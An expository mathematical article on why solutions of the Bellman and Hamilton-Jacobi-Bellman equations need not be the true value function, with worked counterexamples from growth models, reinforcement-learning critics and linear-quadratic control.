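# Whether a learned value function that satisfies the Bellman equation must be the true one

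## The Bellman equation, its continuous-time form and the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible over time by acting and observing the results. Many of its methods use a value function, which assigns to each situation the total reward to expect from there onward. Programmers can rarely compare an estimate with the true value function, because that would take a complete model of the environment or an endless supply of trials. They can run a weaker test by checking whether the estimate is consistent from one moment to the next. The value of the present situation should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. This condition is called the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the theory behind it with coworkers in the 1950s. In continuous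 time, the condition becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation, which control engineers and macroeconomists use for the same purpose.

The true value function normally satisfies the equation. The converse matters more in practice, because someone who has trained an estimate to fit the equation wants to conclude that the estimate is right. The converse is a theorem for some problems and false for others. *On the Fragility of the Basis on the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation* (Hosoya, 2022) gives a simple model of economic growth whose HJB equation has infinitely many solutions, none of which is the value function.

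### States, policies and values

*Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) adapts an example from work by the economist John Rust, in which a bus workshop decides when to replace engines. The state is what the decision-maker needs to know at a given moment, here an engine's mileage. An action is a choice available in that state, either replacing the engine or running it for another period. Each action brings a reward, a single number that in this example is mostly a cost. The state then changes, with the mileage returning to zero after a replacement and otherwise growing by a random amount. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state, such as replacing any engine whose mileage exceeds a certain limit.

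The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 due in ten steps counts as about 0.35 now. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected total of discounted future rewards if the policy chooses every action. The value function of the problem gives the highest such total that any policy can reach from each state.

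Both functions satisfy a Bellman equation. For a fixed policy it reads

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ],

where s is the current state, r the reward that the policy's action brings, s′ the state that follows, and E the average over whatever is random. For the best policy a maximum over actions comes in front:

V(s) = max over a of E[ r + γ V(s′) ].

In either form, the equation reduces a problem with an infinite future to one with two periods, the present and everything after it. It must hold at every state, and V appears on both sides, so it is a system of equations with one unknown per state. Much of reinforcement learning uses a variant of the value function, usually written Q(s, a), that assigns a value to each pair of state and action and satisfies an equation of the same form.

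Given any estimate V, the greedy policy takes the action with the highest expected value of r + γ V(s′) in each state. Sargent and Stachurski prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to the true value function. A policy that is greedy with respect to a wrong estimate is not guaranteed to be optimal.

They also prove that if a problem has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, the value function is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation. Likewise, each fixed policy's value function is the only solution to that policy's Bellman equation. The proof uses the fact that applying the right-hand side of the equation to any two different candidate functions brings them closer together.

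### The simplest second solution

An example shows how that result depends on finiteness. An agent follows a path that never ends and never returns to an earlier point, with no decisions to make. Each step gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the true value at every step is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The Bellman equation for this path is V(t) = 1 + 0.9 V(t + 1), where t counts the steps. The constant 10 satisfies it, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. But so does

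V(t) = 10 + z × 0.9⁻ᵗ

for any number z whatever. Going one step along the path divides the extra term by 0.9, and the discount factor multiplies it by 0.9 again, so the two cancel and the equation holds exactly at every step. With z = 1 the estimate is 11 at the start, an error of 1. By step 10 the error is about 2.87, by step 50 about 194, and by step 100 about 37,600. A function that satisfies the equation exactly without being the value function is a spurious solution, and this path has one for every z other than zero.

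If the path is instead a loop that returns to its starting point after N steps, the rewards are the same and the true value is still 10. The estimate must give the starting point the same value on every visit, but the extra term grows by a factor of 0.9⁻ᴺ each time around the loop, so z must be 0. Spurious solutions can't occur with finitely many states because their errors would have to keep growing.

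Lee and Sutton (2017), in *Integral Policy Iterations for Reinforcement Learning Problems in Continuous Time and Space*, prove a general version of what goes wrong on the endless path. They consider a deterministic system that evolves in continuous time under a fixed policy whose true value is finite everywhere. Suppose a function v satisfies the Bellman equation, and the policy runs for a time t from a state x. As t grows, the value that v gives to the state reached, discounted back to the start, approaches the error of v at x. On the endless path with z = 1, this discounted value after t steps is 0.9ᵗ × (10 + 0.9⁻ᵗ). It starts at 11, falls to about 4.5 at step 10 and 1.05 at step 50, and approaches 1, which is the error at the start.

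So a solution is the true value function of the policy if and only if its discounted leftover vanishes from every starting state. This requirement is called the transversality condition. Lee and Sutton add that if the discount factor is below 1 and the true value function is bounded, every bounded solution meets the condition and is therefore the true one, because discounting drives any bounded quantity to zero. The spurious solutions on the endless path grow without limit, so this result does not apply to them.

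### Shrinking the time step

The HJB equation comes from the Bellman equation for the best policy by letting the time between decisions shrink to nothing. Let each step last a short time Δ. Reward now flows at a rate r(s, a), so one step brings about r(s, a)Δ. The state, which for simplicity is a single number, moves at a speed f(s, a), so the next state is about s + f(s, a)Δ, and its value is about V(s) + V′(s) f(s, a)Δ, where V′ is the slope of V. In place of the discount factor there is a discount rate ρ, and over one short step the future loses a fraction of about ρΔ of its worth. The Bellman equation becomes

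V(s) ≈ max over a of { r(s, a)Δ + (1 − ρΔ) [ V(s) + V′(s) f(s, a)Δ ] }.

Subtract V(s) from both sides, divide by Δ, and let Δ go to zero. The terms in Δ² disappear, and what remains is the HJB equation:

ρ V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + V′(s) f(s, a) }.

The left side is the return that an asset worth V(s) must earn at the rate ρ. The right side is the return from the best action, which is the current rate of reward plus the rate at which the value changes. Lee and Sutton take the same limit but keep the discount factor, so −ln γ takes the place of ρ. A discount factor of 0.9 per unit of time corresponds to a rate of about 0.105.

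In a growth model the state is a stock of capital k, the action is a rate of consumption c, and the reward is the utility u(c) of consuming. Capital grows by whatever the economy produces, f(k), minus what people consume. The equation is then

ρ V(k) = sup over c ≥ 0 of { u(c) + (f(k) − c) V′(k) },

with a supremum, or least upper bound, instead of a maximum because there may be no best rate of consumption.

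The derivation is informal. It assumes that V is differentiable and that the small terms stay small after maximizing over all possible futures. The second assumption can fail in growth models. The spurious solutions also remain in continuous time. On the endless path, with reward flowing at rate 1 and the position advancing with time, the HJB equation is ρV = 1 + V′. Its solutions are 1/ρ + z e^(ρt), the true value plus the same kind of growing term as in discrete time.

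Sargent and Stachurski prove that, in continuous time, the value function is the only solution of the HJB equation when the discount rate is positive and there are finitely many states and actions. With finitely many states, the system jumps between states at random times, and the equation has sums over possible jumps instead of slopes. Lee and Sutton work with a continuous state space. They prove uniqueness for a fixed policy under the transversality condition, but for the HJB equation they explicitly assume that exactly one function among the finite value functions of policies solves it.

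### Classical and viscosity solutions

Since the HJB equation contains a slope, it matters what counts as a solution. A classical solution has a continuous derivative and satisfies the equation at every point. Many control problems have no classical solution because the true value function has a kink.

A person in a corridor 20 metres long, with an exit at each end, can walk at one metre per second in either direction. They receive a reward of 1 on leaving by either exit and nothing before that, and they discount the future at ρ = 0.1 per second. The best policy is to walk to the nearer exit. If that exit is d metres away, the value V is e^(−0.1d), which is 1 at the exits and falls to about 0.37 in the middle, where the graph has a sharp corner. V has no derivative there, so the HJB equation, which here reduces to ρV = |V′|, cannot be applied at that point.

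If the equation only has to hold where the slope exists, infinitely many wrong functions satisfy it. For example, e^(0.1d) also equals 1 at both exits and satisfies ρV = |V′| everywhere except in the middle, where it peaks at about 2.72. It therefore gives the middle of the corridor a higher value than any available reward, and an agent following the greedy policy under it walks toward the peak and never leaves. Zigzags between the two functions provide infinitely many more such candidates.

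Viscosity solutions, which the mathematicians Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in the early 1980s, allow kinks but only of the right kind. The idea is to borrow a slope from smooth curves that touch the function. A continuous function V is a viscosity solution if it passes two comparisons at every point:

- For any smooth curve that touches V from below, put the curve's slope into the right-hand side of the HJB equation in place of V′. The result must be at most ρV.
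- For any smooth curve that touches V from above, the result must be at least ρV.

Where V is differentiable, every smooth curve that touches it has the same slope as V, so the two inequalities reduce to the equation. At the valley in the corridor, no smooth curve can touch V from above, and those that touch from below have slopes small enough to satisfy their inequality. At the false peak, a horizontal line touches V from above. Its slope is zero, which makes the right-hand side zero, but ρV is about 0.27, so the peak violates the inequality for curves touching from above.

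The corridor is a small example of a wider problem. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning in the Continuous Case*, Munos (2000) showed that learning by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting an estimate in small steps to reduce its error, can converge to a function that satisfies the HJB equation almost everywhere but is not the value function. For the control problems in that paper, requiring a viscosity solution fully resolves the problem, because the value function is the equation's only viscosity solution.

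It is not complete in general. Hosoya (2021), in *On the Basis of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation in Economic Dynamics*, gives three growth models that fail in different ways, all with a finite value function. One has no classical solution, and its value function is not a viscosity solution either. Another has infinitely many classical solutions with the value function among them, so that someone who solved the equation would hold the right answer without knowing which it was. In the remaining model there are again infinitely many classical solutions, but the value function is not even a viscosity solution. (Hosoya prints the two viscosity inequalities with their signs reversed, an order under which the true value in the corridor would fail. The counterexamples do not depend on it, since their proofs use the equation only at points where the function has a slope.)

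### How critics learn, and what it means to satisfy the equation

The critic is the part of a reinforcement learning agent that estimates values, and is now usually a neural network. It has to be an approximation because there can be too many states to store a value for each. Sargent and Stachurski give the example of a bookseller who stocks between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 titles. That allows 11¹⁰⁰ possible inventories, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

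Programmers train a critic on recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For every transition, they compare the critic's output Q(s, a) with the target r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take next. The difference is the temporal-difference error. Its average over the possible rewards, next states and next actions is the Bellman error, which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation at that state and action. The value error is instead the gap between the critic's estimate and the true value.

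*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of using this signal. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the critic to minimize the squared difference, which changes both the output and the target. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed while it moves the output toward it, then recomputes the target from the updated critic and repeats. The two methods can arrive at quite different estimates. But neither loss includes the true value, and both fall to zero once the two sides of the equation agree on every recorded transition. Neither method would correct a critic that began with the estimate 10 + 0.9⁻ᵗ on the endless path.

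Whether such a critic is correct depends on what "satisfies the Bellman equation" means. Researchers use this phrase and "Bellman-consistent" for three different situations.

**Exact at every state.** Here the Bellman error is zero everywhere, including at states the agent has never visited. Whether the estimate must then be the value function is a mathematical question. A single counterexample shows that some condition is missing. A verification theorem states the extra conditions under which a solution must be the value function, for the problems it covers. Fujimoto and colleagues work with a discount factor below 1 and cite the standard result that, in this setting, the Bellman error is zero at all state-action pairs if and only if the value error is zero at all of them.

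**Exact only on the data.** The Bellman error may be zero at every state-action pair in the training set but unchecked elsewhere. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the solution is not unique if the data lack even one state-action pair that the policy would reach from the pairs in the data. Their example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The data contain only one transition, from the first state to the second. If the critic assigns C to the first state and C/γ to the second, the equation holds exactly on the data for any C, however large.

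The same thing happens on the endless path if the data include only its first ten transitions. The estimate with z = 1 then rises from 11 at the start to 12.87 at step 10, while the true value is 10 throughout. These estimates are bounded and look plausible, so requiring boundedness doesn't exclude them, although it rules out the spurious solutions on the full path. The finite uniqueness theorem doesn't help either. It always applies, because a computer can represent only finitely many states, but it requires the equation to hold at every one of them, and a data set for the bookseller would contain only a tiny fraction.

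Proofs can show that many exact solutions exist in this situation, but not, by themselves, which one a given network will reach. That depends on coverage (how much of what the policy would visit is in the data) and on inductive bias (a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well). Finding out requires experiments in which the true values are known.

A trained critic usually satisfies the Bellman equation only approximately, with a Bellman error that is small but not zero. The question is then how large the value error can be for a given Bellman error. It can be larger than the Bellman error suggests. For example, when the discount factor is 0.9, an estimate that is too high by 1 at every state has a Bellman error of only 0.1, because the overestimate raises one side of the equation by 1 and the other by 0.9. Error bounds give the worst case. Finding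 out how close real critics come to it requires running the agent's policy and comparing the rewards it collects with the values its critic predicted.

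## Proofs of non-uniqueness in growth models

Economists call the growth model above the Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans model, after Frank Ramsey, who proposed it in 1928, and David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans, who made it easier to work with in 1965. It is the usual textbook model of how much an economy should save. A planner chooses the rate of consumption c for every moment from now on, and output f(k) that people do not consume becomes new capital.

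Neither capital nor consumption can be negative, but nothing limits how fast people may consume. The planner can run down the stock itself at any speed, and can change the rate abruptly. As a result there may be no best plan, only plans that come closer and closer to some total without reaching it. The value function is therefore the least upper bound of what all possible plans can earn from a given stock. The HJB equation, as before, is

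ρV(k) = sup over c ≥ 0 of { u(c) + (f(k) − c) V′(k) }.

The slope V′(k) is the worth of one more unit of capital, so choosing c means trading utility now against capital for later.

Hosoya keeps this model and varies only u, f and ρ. Unusually, the utility functions in his three counterexamples all include the linear term c, so an extra unit of consumption always adds at least 1 to utility, however much people already consume.

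### Two economies whose value function fails the equation

Suppose first that utility is simply u(c) = c. If a candidate V has a slope below 1 at some level of capital, a unit is worth more consumed than kept, and consuming faster always adds to the right-hand side, which is then infinite. A solution must therefore have a slope of at least 1 everywhere. With such a slope, consuming nothing is as good as any other choice, and the equation shrinks to

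ρV(k) = f(k) V′(k).

Hosoya's simplest example has f(k) = k and ρ = 2. Capital grows at rate 1, but the planner discounts the future at rate 2, so saving is never better than consuming now. The planner can't consume the whole stock instantly, because consumption is a rate, but consuming at a very high rate uses up the stock almost immediately and gives a total value just under k. Hosoya proves that no plan can achieve more than k, so the value function is V(k) = k.

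The function V(k) = k does not satisfy the HJB equation. Its slope is 1, so the right-hand side is c + (k − c) = k for every choice of c, while the left-hand side is 2k. It is not a viscosity solution either, because it has no kinks. No other differentiable function satisfies the HJB equation. The only solutions of the shortened equation, 2V = kV′, are multiples of k², and the slope of any such function falls below 1 near k = 0, where the right-hand side of the HJB equation becomes infinite.

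Someone who tried to solve this model would at least notice that something was wrong, because it has no classical solution, but the next example has no such sign of a problem.

Keep u(c) = c, but let output be f(k) = √k, so that each further unit of capital adds less output than the one before. The discount rate can be any positive number. The shortened equation is now ρV = √k V′, and its solutions are

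V(k) = A e^(2ρ√k − 2ρ),

where the constant A is the value at k = 1. The slope of such a function becomes infinitely steep both as k approaches zero and as k grows without limit. In between it has a lowest point, whose height is proportional to A. If A is large enough, the slope is at least 1 everywhere and the function satisfies the HJB equation at every level of capital. That makes infinitely many classical solutions.

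Hosoya shows that the value function is not one of them, without computing it. He first shows that it is finite. The graph of √k never rises above its tangent line at k = 1/(4ρ²), so an economy whose output followed the tangent line would produce at least as much at every level of capital. The best total in that economy is k + 1/(4ρ²), so the original economy's value function cannot exceed it.

The next step is to show that the value function is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Given two starting stocks and a plan for each, a planner who starts halfway between them can follow the average of the two capital paths. Because √k is concave, the average stock produces at least the average of the two outputs, which leaves at least the average consumption. The planner can therefore earn at least the average of the two totals. The same holds for any other weighted average of the two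 stocks.

But the exponential functions above all have slopes that eventually rise without limit, so none of them is concave and none can be the value function. Allowing viscosity solutions again makes no difference, because a concave function has a slope almost everywhere and a viscosity solution must satisfy the equation wherever it has a slope. Any concave viscosity solution would therefore belong to the exponential family, which contains no concave function.

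With ρ = 1/2, the value function is easy to work out. If capital k is below 1, the best plan is to consume nothing until it reaches 1 and then consume the output of 1 forever, which is worth 1/ρ = 2 from that point on. The value at k is therefore 2e^(√k − 1). If k is above 1, the best plan is to consume the excess as quickly as possible and then consume the output of 1 forever, so the value is k + 1.

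The spurious solution with A = 2 is also 2e^(√k − 1), but for every k. It equals the true value when k is at most 1. At k = 4, however, it gives about 5.44 where the true value is 5, and at k = 100 it gives about 16,200 where the true value is 101. The true value function violates the equation at every point above k = 1. At k = 4, for example, the left-hand side is 2.5 and the right-hand side is 2.

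### Infinitely many lines and one correct curve

In the remaining example the value function does satisfy the HJB equation, and the trouble is that it has company. Let u(c) = c + √c, f(k) = k and ρ = 1. Writing p for the slope V′(k), the quantity to maximize on the right-hand side is

kp + √c − (p − 1)c.

If p is 1 or less, this grows without limit as c grows, so a solution must have a slope above 1 everywhere. In that case the expression is largest at c = 1/(4(p − 1)²), where √c − (p − 1)c equals 1/(4(p − 1)). The HJB equation becomes

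V(k) = kV′(k) + 1/(4(V′(k) − 1)).

This is a Clairaut equation, a type that mathematicians have studied since the eighteenth century, and straight lines solve it. If the slope is a constant A, the equation reads

V(k) = Ak + 1/(4(A − 1)),

which is itself a line with slope A. Every number A above 1 therefore gives a classical solution. Differentiating both sides of the Clairaut equation shows what else is possible:

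V″(k) × [ k − 1/(4(V′(k) − 1)²) ] = 0.

Either V″ is zero, which gives the lines, or the bracket is zero, which gives a slope of 1 + 1/(2√k) and the curve V(k) = k + √k.

The curve is the true value function. Capital grows at the same rate at which the planner discounts, so under any plan the discounted total of consumption is at most the initial stock k. The linear part of utility can therefore contribute at most k. The square-root part is concave, so for a given discounted total it is largest when consumption is constant, which limits its contribution to √k. A planner who always consumes exactly the output, c = k, keeps the stock constant and reaches both limits.

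To see how the lines relate to the curve, subtract one from the other:

[ Ak + 1/(4(A − 1)) ] − [ k + √k ] = (A − 1) × ( √k − 1/(2(A − 1)) )².

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it is zero at k = 1/(4(A − 1)²) and positive everywhere else. The lines are therefore the tangents of the true value function, each touching it at that one point and lying above it at every other k.

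With A = 2, the line is V(k) = 2k + 0.25, which touches the curve at k = 0.25. At k = 1 the line gives 2.25, while the true value is 2, but it still satisfies the equation there. The maximizing consumption is 0.25, which gives utility of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Capital grows by 0.75, and each unit is worth 2, which adds 1.5. The right-hand side is therefore 2.25, equal to the left.

| Capital k | True value | Line with A = 1.1 | Line with A = 1.5 | Line with A = 2 |
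|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.775 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 8.25 |
| 25 | 30 | 30 | 38 | 50.25 |
| 100 | 110 | 112.5 | 150.5 | 200.25 |

A network that had learned any of these lines would have zero Bellman error at every level of capital, and checking its shape would not reveal the mistake. The lines are smooth, so they are also viscosity solutions. They increase with capital, and a straight line counts as concave. Their values are roughly right over wide ranges of capital. At k = 1, a planner who relied on the line with A = 2 would consume a quarter of the optimal amount and earn less than under the optimal plan.

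A solution can also combine the curve with one of its tangents. The two have the same slope where they meet, so a function can follow the curve up to that point and the tangent after it without a kink. For example, the function equal to k + √k up to k = 1 and to 1.5k + 0.5 beyond it is another classical solution. It equals the true value up to k = 1, so comparing the two only for small economies would show no error.

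Hosoya points out that he found the true value in this case by first finding the best plan, using the conditions that an optimal plan must meet, and then computing its value. Identifying the curve, rather than one of the lines, as the true value function therefore requires solving the original problem, which leaves little further use for the Bellman equation.

### The step that fails in the textbook derivation

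Economics textbooks contain a proof that the value function always satisfies the HJB equation. The first two counterexamples show that this proof must have a gap. Hosoya looks for it in the version in Anastasios Malliaris and William Brock's 1982 textbook.

Their argument starts from a statement that is true in all three models. Let V be the true value function and t a short period of time. Then V(k) is the least upper bound, over all plans, of the utility earned during the period plus the discounted value of the capital left at the end of it. Subtracting V(k) gives a quantity whose least upper bound over all plans is exactly zero. For a short period this quantity is

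t × [ u(c) + (f(k) − c) V′(k) − ρV(k) ] + o(t),

where c is consumption at the start and o(t) stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than t itself. The only part of the plan that appears in the bracket is c. The textbook argument therefore replaces the supremum over all plans with a supremum over c, divides by t, lets t go to zero so that the remainder vanishes, and arrives at the HJB equation.

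However, the remainder depends on the whole plan. It shrinks faster than t for any one plan, but the supremum is over all plans, and for any period, however short, there may be another plan under which the remainder is still large.

The economy with u(c) = c, f(k) = k and ρ = 2, whose value function is V(k) = k, shows how large the remainder can be. With initial capital k = 1 and a period of t = 0.01, the bracket is c + (1 − c) − 2 = −1 for any c, so the main term is −0.01. If the planner consumes at a rate of 1, which keeps capital constant, the remainder is about 0.0001. This is a hundredth the size of the main term, and the fraction would be even smaller over a shorter period. If the planner consumes at a rate of 10,000, the capital runs out after about a hundredth of the period, and the remainder is about 0.00995, which cancels nearly all of the main term.

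Faster plans come even closer to zero, which is the least upper bound, as the starting statement requires. Dropping the remainder leaves the claim that −1 equals 0.

In his earlier paper, *On the Basis*, Hosoya also points out that the derivation assumes that the value function has a slope and that consumption changes continuously, but the model guarantees neither. He could not tell then whether this gap or the remainder mattered more. In *On the Fragility*, he concludes that the remainder does, because the example with square-root output still works without changes when the planner may choose only continuous consumption, a restriction that removes many of the other gaps.

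Both failures occur because there is no best plan. In the first economy, and in the second when capital is above 1, the planner wants to get rid of capital instantly, but any feasible plan takes some time and can be improved by a faster one. When a best plan exists, one can evaluate the remainder along that plan alone, without taking a supremum. Hosoya proves that this repairs the derivation. The value function is a classical solution if there is an optimal plan with continuous consumption from every starting stock, and u and f meet mild conditions.

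The tangent lines still solve the equation even if the derivation is repaired. An optimal plan exists in that model from every starting stock, and the value function satisfies the equation, as the textbook says. But even a sound derivation would not prove the converse, that every solution of the equation is the value function.

### Barles's earlier example

Mathematicians had known for decades that this could happen. Barles (1990), in *An approach of deterministic control problems with unbounded data*, studied problems with no limit on how fast a system can move, and noted that in general one cannot derive the Bellman equation for them in the usual way.

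One of his examples is a system that can move at any speed without adding to its cost, and whose running cost depends only on its position. With a discount rate of 1, the infimum of its total cost equals the infimum of the running cost over all positions, because the system can reach a low-cost position in almost no time. The value function is therefore constant. Yet by the usual definition, this constant is a viscosity solution only if the running cost is also constant. If no position has the lowest running cost, there is no optimal path, even if the system can jump between positions. The planner who wants to consume everything at once faces much the same problem.

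Another example in the paper has infinitely many viscosity solutions because the equation allows any value in a range at one point. Barles attributes this to the system's ability to move almost infinitely fast at negligible cost.

He also found that under a weaker definition of viscosity solution, due to Hitoshi Ishii, the value function is always a solution, provided it is bounded and the problem meets some regularity conditions. It is also the largest function that passes one of the definition's two comparisons. Barles's problems minimize costs, so in a problem that maximizes rewards, the value function is the smallest rather than the largest. The theorem doesn't cover Hosoya's models, because their values are unbounded, but they fit the pattern. The true value lies below every tangent line except where they touch, and it is never above any of the exponential solutions in the square-root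 economy.

*Violation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation in Economic Dynamics* (Hosoya, 2022), slides for a talk, describes two possibilities that this older work left open. Either such examples never arise in economic models, or the proof that economists use is wrong. Economists could treat Barles's example as a problem for other fields because the textbook proof seemed to cover their models. Hosoya's counterexamples show that the proof is wrong even in the most traditional model of economic growth.

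### How much of economics this affects

Macroeconomists rely most on the HJB equation for growth models that include random shocks and are too complicated to solve directly. According to Hosoya, they take it almost for granted that the value function is the equation's only classical solution, and they usually start using the equation before anyone has shown that a best plan exists. He concludes that many of these studies are "in a very precarious position". A careful economist would treat a solution as a candidate and then prove that it is the value function, but Hosoya warns that this may be extremely difficult.

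Hosoya's first paper lists five assumptions about the model, and all three counterexamples violate only one, the same one each time. That assumption requires the worth of an extra unit of consumption to fall steadily, from infinity when people consume nothing toward zero as they consume more. With u(c) = c, an extra unit is always worth 1, and with u(c) = c + √c, its worth falls toward 1 but never below it. Economists normally choose utility functions that meet the requirement, such as the logarithm. Hosoya's later theorems, which add further conditions, establish that the value function is the only solution of a suitable kind in many standard growth models. The examples therefore give little reason to doubt published results from those models, but they are good evidence that a solution needs further argument before anyone calls it the value function.

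An ordinary utility function does not by itself guarantee a unique solution. *The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation in Economic Dynamics with a Non-Smooth Fiscal Policy* (Hosoya, 2024) gives a short example with u(c) = −1/c and f(k) = √k. This utility function meets the requirement that the other three violate, yet the constant function V(k) = 0 satisfies the HJB equation. Since V has zero slope, the right-hand side is the least upper bound of −1/c, which is zero because −1/c approaches zero as consumption grows. The true value is negative at every level of capital, because every amount of consumption brings negative utility. With ρ = 1/2 and k = 1, for instance, the best plan is to consume the output of 1 forever, and its value is −2.

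The constant can be identified as spurious because, unlike the true value function, it does not rise with capital. Hosoya therefore looks for solutions only among functions that are increasing and concave and do not grow too fast. The tangent lines are also increasing and concave, so those two properties would not have been enough to exclude them in the model where they arise. In that model, the utility function has to change. Conditions on the model and conditions on the candidate function each exclude spurious solutions that the other would allow.

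Hosoya's *On the Basis* presents its theorems as a credible foundation for many existing studies. He is more doubtful in *On the Fragility*, where he proves that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the value function satisfies the HJB equation exactly when an optimal plan exists from every starting stock. Proving that the value function satisfies the equation is then as hard as proving that an optimal plan exists, which is often very hard in continuous time. His theorems also leave out random shocks, and economists use the equation most in models with shocks. He advises them to state the extra conditions under which they use the equation rather than give it up, and he regards extending the theory to models with shocks as urgent.

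## Proofs of non-uniqueness in control and reinforcement learning

Spurious solutions to the Bellman equation exist in standard control engineering and reinforcement learning problems as well as in growth models. The smallest example has a single state that leads back to itself, with a reward of 0 at every step and no discounting. The true value is 0 because the agent never collects any reward, but the Bellman equation is V = 0 + V, which every number satisfies.

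The uniqueness theorem for finitely many states does not cover this loop because it requires a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the equation would be V = 0.9V, and 0 would be the only solution. Without discounting, an error doesn't have to grow the way it does on the endless path, so it can persist even in a loop.

### Linear-quadratic control

Control engineers often need to hold a system near a target, such as a drone at a fixed point in the air, without using too much effort. In the linear-quadratic version, the state's rate of change is linear in the state and the control, and the cost is quadratic in both. Engineers minimize cost rather than maximize reward, so the value function here is the lowest possible total cost from each state, and the HJB equation contains a minimum instead of a maximum.

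In the simplest case the state x is a single number, the target is 0, and all the constants are 1. The state moves at the rate x + u, where u is the control, so without control it drifts away from the target. Cost accumulates at the rate x² + u², with no discounting. The HJB equation is

0 = min over u of { x² + u² + V′(x)(x + u) }.

Suppose that V(x) = px² for some number p. The slope is then 2px, and the best control is u = −px. Substituting both gives x²(1 + 2p − p²) = 0, which holds for every x only if

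p² − 2p − 1 = 0.

The roots are p = 1 + √2, about 2.414, and p = 1 − √2, about −0.414.

Under the control u = −px, the state moves at the rate (1 − p)x. With the positive root this is −1.414x, so the state shrinks toward the target. With the negative root it is +1.414x, so the control pushes the state away from the target faster than it would drift by itself. The true cost is then infinite, but the estimate is −0.414x², which is negative even though the cost never can be. The estimate still satisfies the equation because it falls at the same rate as cost accumulates. As on the endless path, the error is carried along with the state, which goes to infinity.

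A solution can also be right in one region and wrong in another, as in the growth model with the tangent lines. The function equal to 2.414x² for positive x and −0.414x² for negative x has zero slope at the target from both sides, so it is differentiable there and satisfies the equation everywhere.

### Counting the solutions

You, Molu and Abraham (2025), in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, study the same problem with n state variables. The state moves at the rate Ax + Bu and the cost rate is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where A, B, Q and R are matrices. With V(x) = xᵀPx, the HJB equation becomes the algebraic Riccati equation, the matrix version of the quadratic above:

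AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0.

To find its solutions, they combine the four known matrices into a matrix H with 2n rows and columns. H describes how the state x and the vector Px change together under the control that P prescribes. Along each eigenvector of H, the two grow or shrink at a fixed rate, called its eigenvalue. Any n of the 2n eigenvectors give a solution P if their state parts span the n-dimensional state space. Their eigenvalues are the rates at which the system grows or shrinks under the resulting control.

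These eigenvalues come in pairs, λ and −λ. If the control can steer the system anywhere and the cost reflects every movement of the state, half of the eigenvalues make the state shrink and the other half make it grow, so only one choice of n eigenvectors stabilizes the system. In the example with one state variable, H has eigenvalues √2 and −√2, and each gives one of the two roots.

There are (2n choose n) ways to choose n eigenvectors from 2n, so You and colleagues conclude that the equation has at least that many solutions, only one of which stabilizes the system. This minimum is 2 for one state variable, 6 for two and 184,756 for ten.

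This count is too high. For example, a system can consist of two independent parts, one moving at the rate x₁ + u₁ and the other at 2x₂ + u₂, each with a cost of its state squared plus its control squared. The first part has the roots 1 ± √2 and the second has the roots 2 ± √5. Pairing one root from each gives four solutions, not six. The other two choices take both eigenvectors from the same part, which leaves the other part without a value.

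In other systems the extra choices do produce a matrix P, but it is not symmetric. Such a matrix is no use as a value function, because xᵀPx depends only on the symmetric part of P, and that part need not solve the equation. Ammar, Benner and Mehrmann explain that the symmetric solutions correspond to a restricted class of choices, known as Lagrangian subspaces. When the eigenvalues are real and all different, each choice in this class takes exactly one eigenvector from each pair, which gives 2ⁿ solutions, or 1,024 for ten state variables. Some systems have more solutions than either formula gives. You and colleagues work through an example with two state variables in which every matrix is the identity. A solution there can use the right root along one axis and the wrong root along the perpendicular one. There are infinitely many such solutions because the axes can point in any direction.

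The correction doesn't affect their main conclusion. The number of quadratic solutions can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and only one of them stabilizes the system. Neural networks that You and colleagues trained on such equations often converged to one of the other solutions.

The discrete-time Riccati equation also typically has several solutions, according to *Iterative and doubling algorithms for Riccati-type matrix equations* (2020), and You and colleagues prove that only one of them stabilizes the system. Alpago and Ferrante (2018), in *Families of Solutions of Algebraic Riccati Equations*, study a related equation that describes how the other solutions differ from a known one. They cite a classical theorem that, under certain conditions, matches this equation's symmetric solutions one for one with the invariant subspaces of an n × n matrix. If that matrix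 has n different real eigenvalues, it has 2ⁿ such subspaces, so the number of solutions is the same as in continuous time. They also show that without one of those conditions there can be infinitely many families of solutions.

### Adding a discount

Suppose that the engineer discounts costs at the rate 1/τ, where τ is a time constant. You and colleagues prove that, for quadratic solutions, this has the same effect on the equation as subtracting 1/(2τ) from the rate at which each state variable drifts away by itself. In the example with one state variable, the equation for p becomes

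p² − (2 − 1/τ)p − 1 = 0.

For τ = 1, the roots are about 1.618 and −0.618. The product of the roots is −1 for any τ, so one root is always positive and the other negative. Discounting therefore changes the spurious solution but does not remove it.

Under heavy discounting, the true solution may no longer stabilize the system. With τ = 0.25, the roots are 0.414 and −2.414. The positive root is still the value function, but the state grows at the rate 0.586x under the best policy because distant costs count for too little to be worth preventing. Someone looking for a stabilizing solution would reject both roots. You and colleagues prove only that at most one solution stabilizes a discounted system, and they note that none does if τ is too small.

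### Whether continuous states are the cause

You et al. describe their result as a failure of uniqueness in "continuous state spaces". This description is too broad, because the standard uniqueness proof, which they reproduce for finitely many states, works for any number of states.

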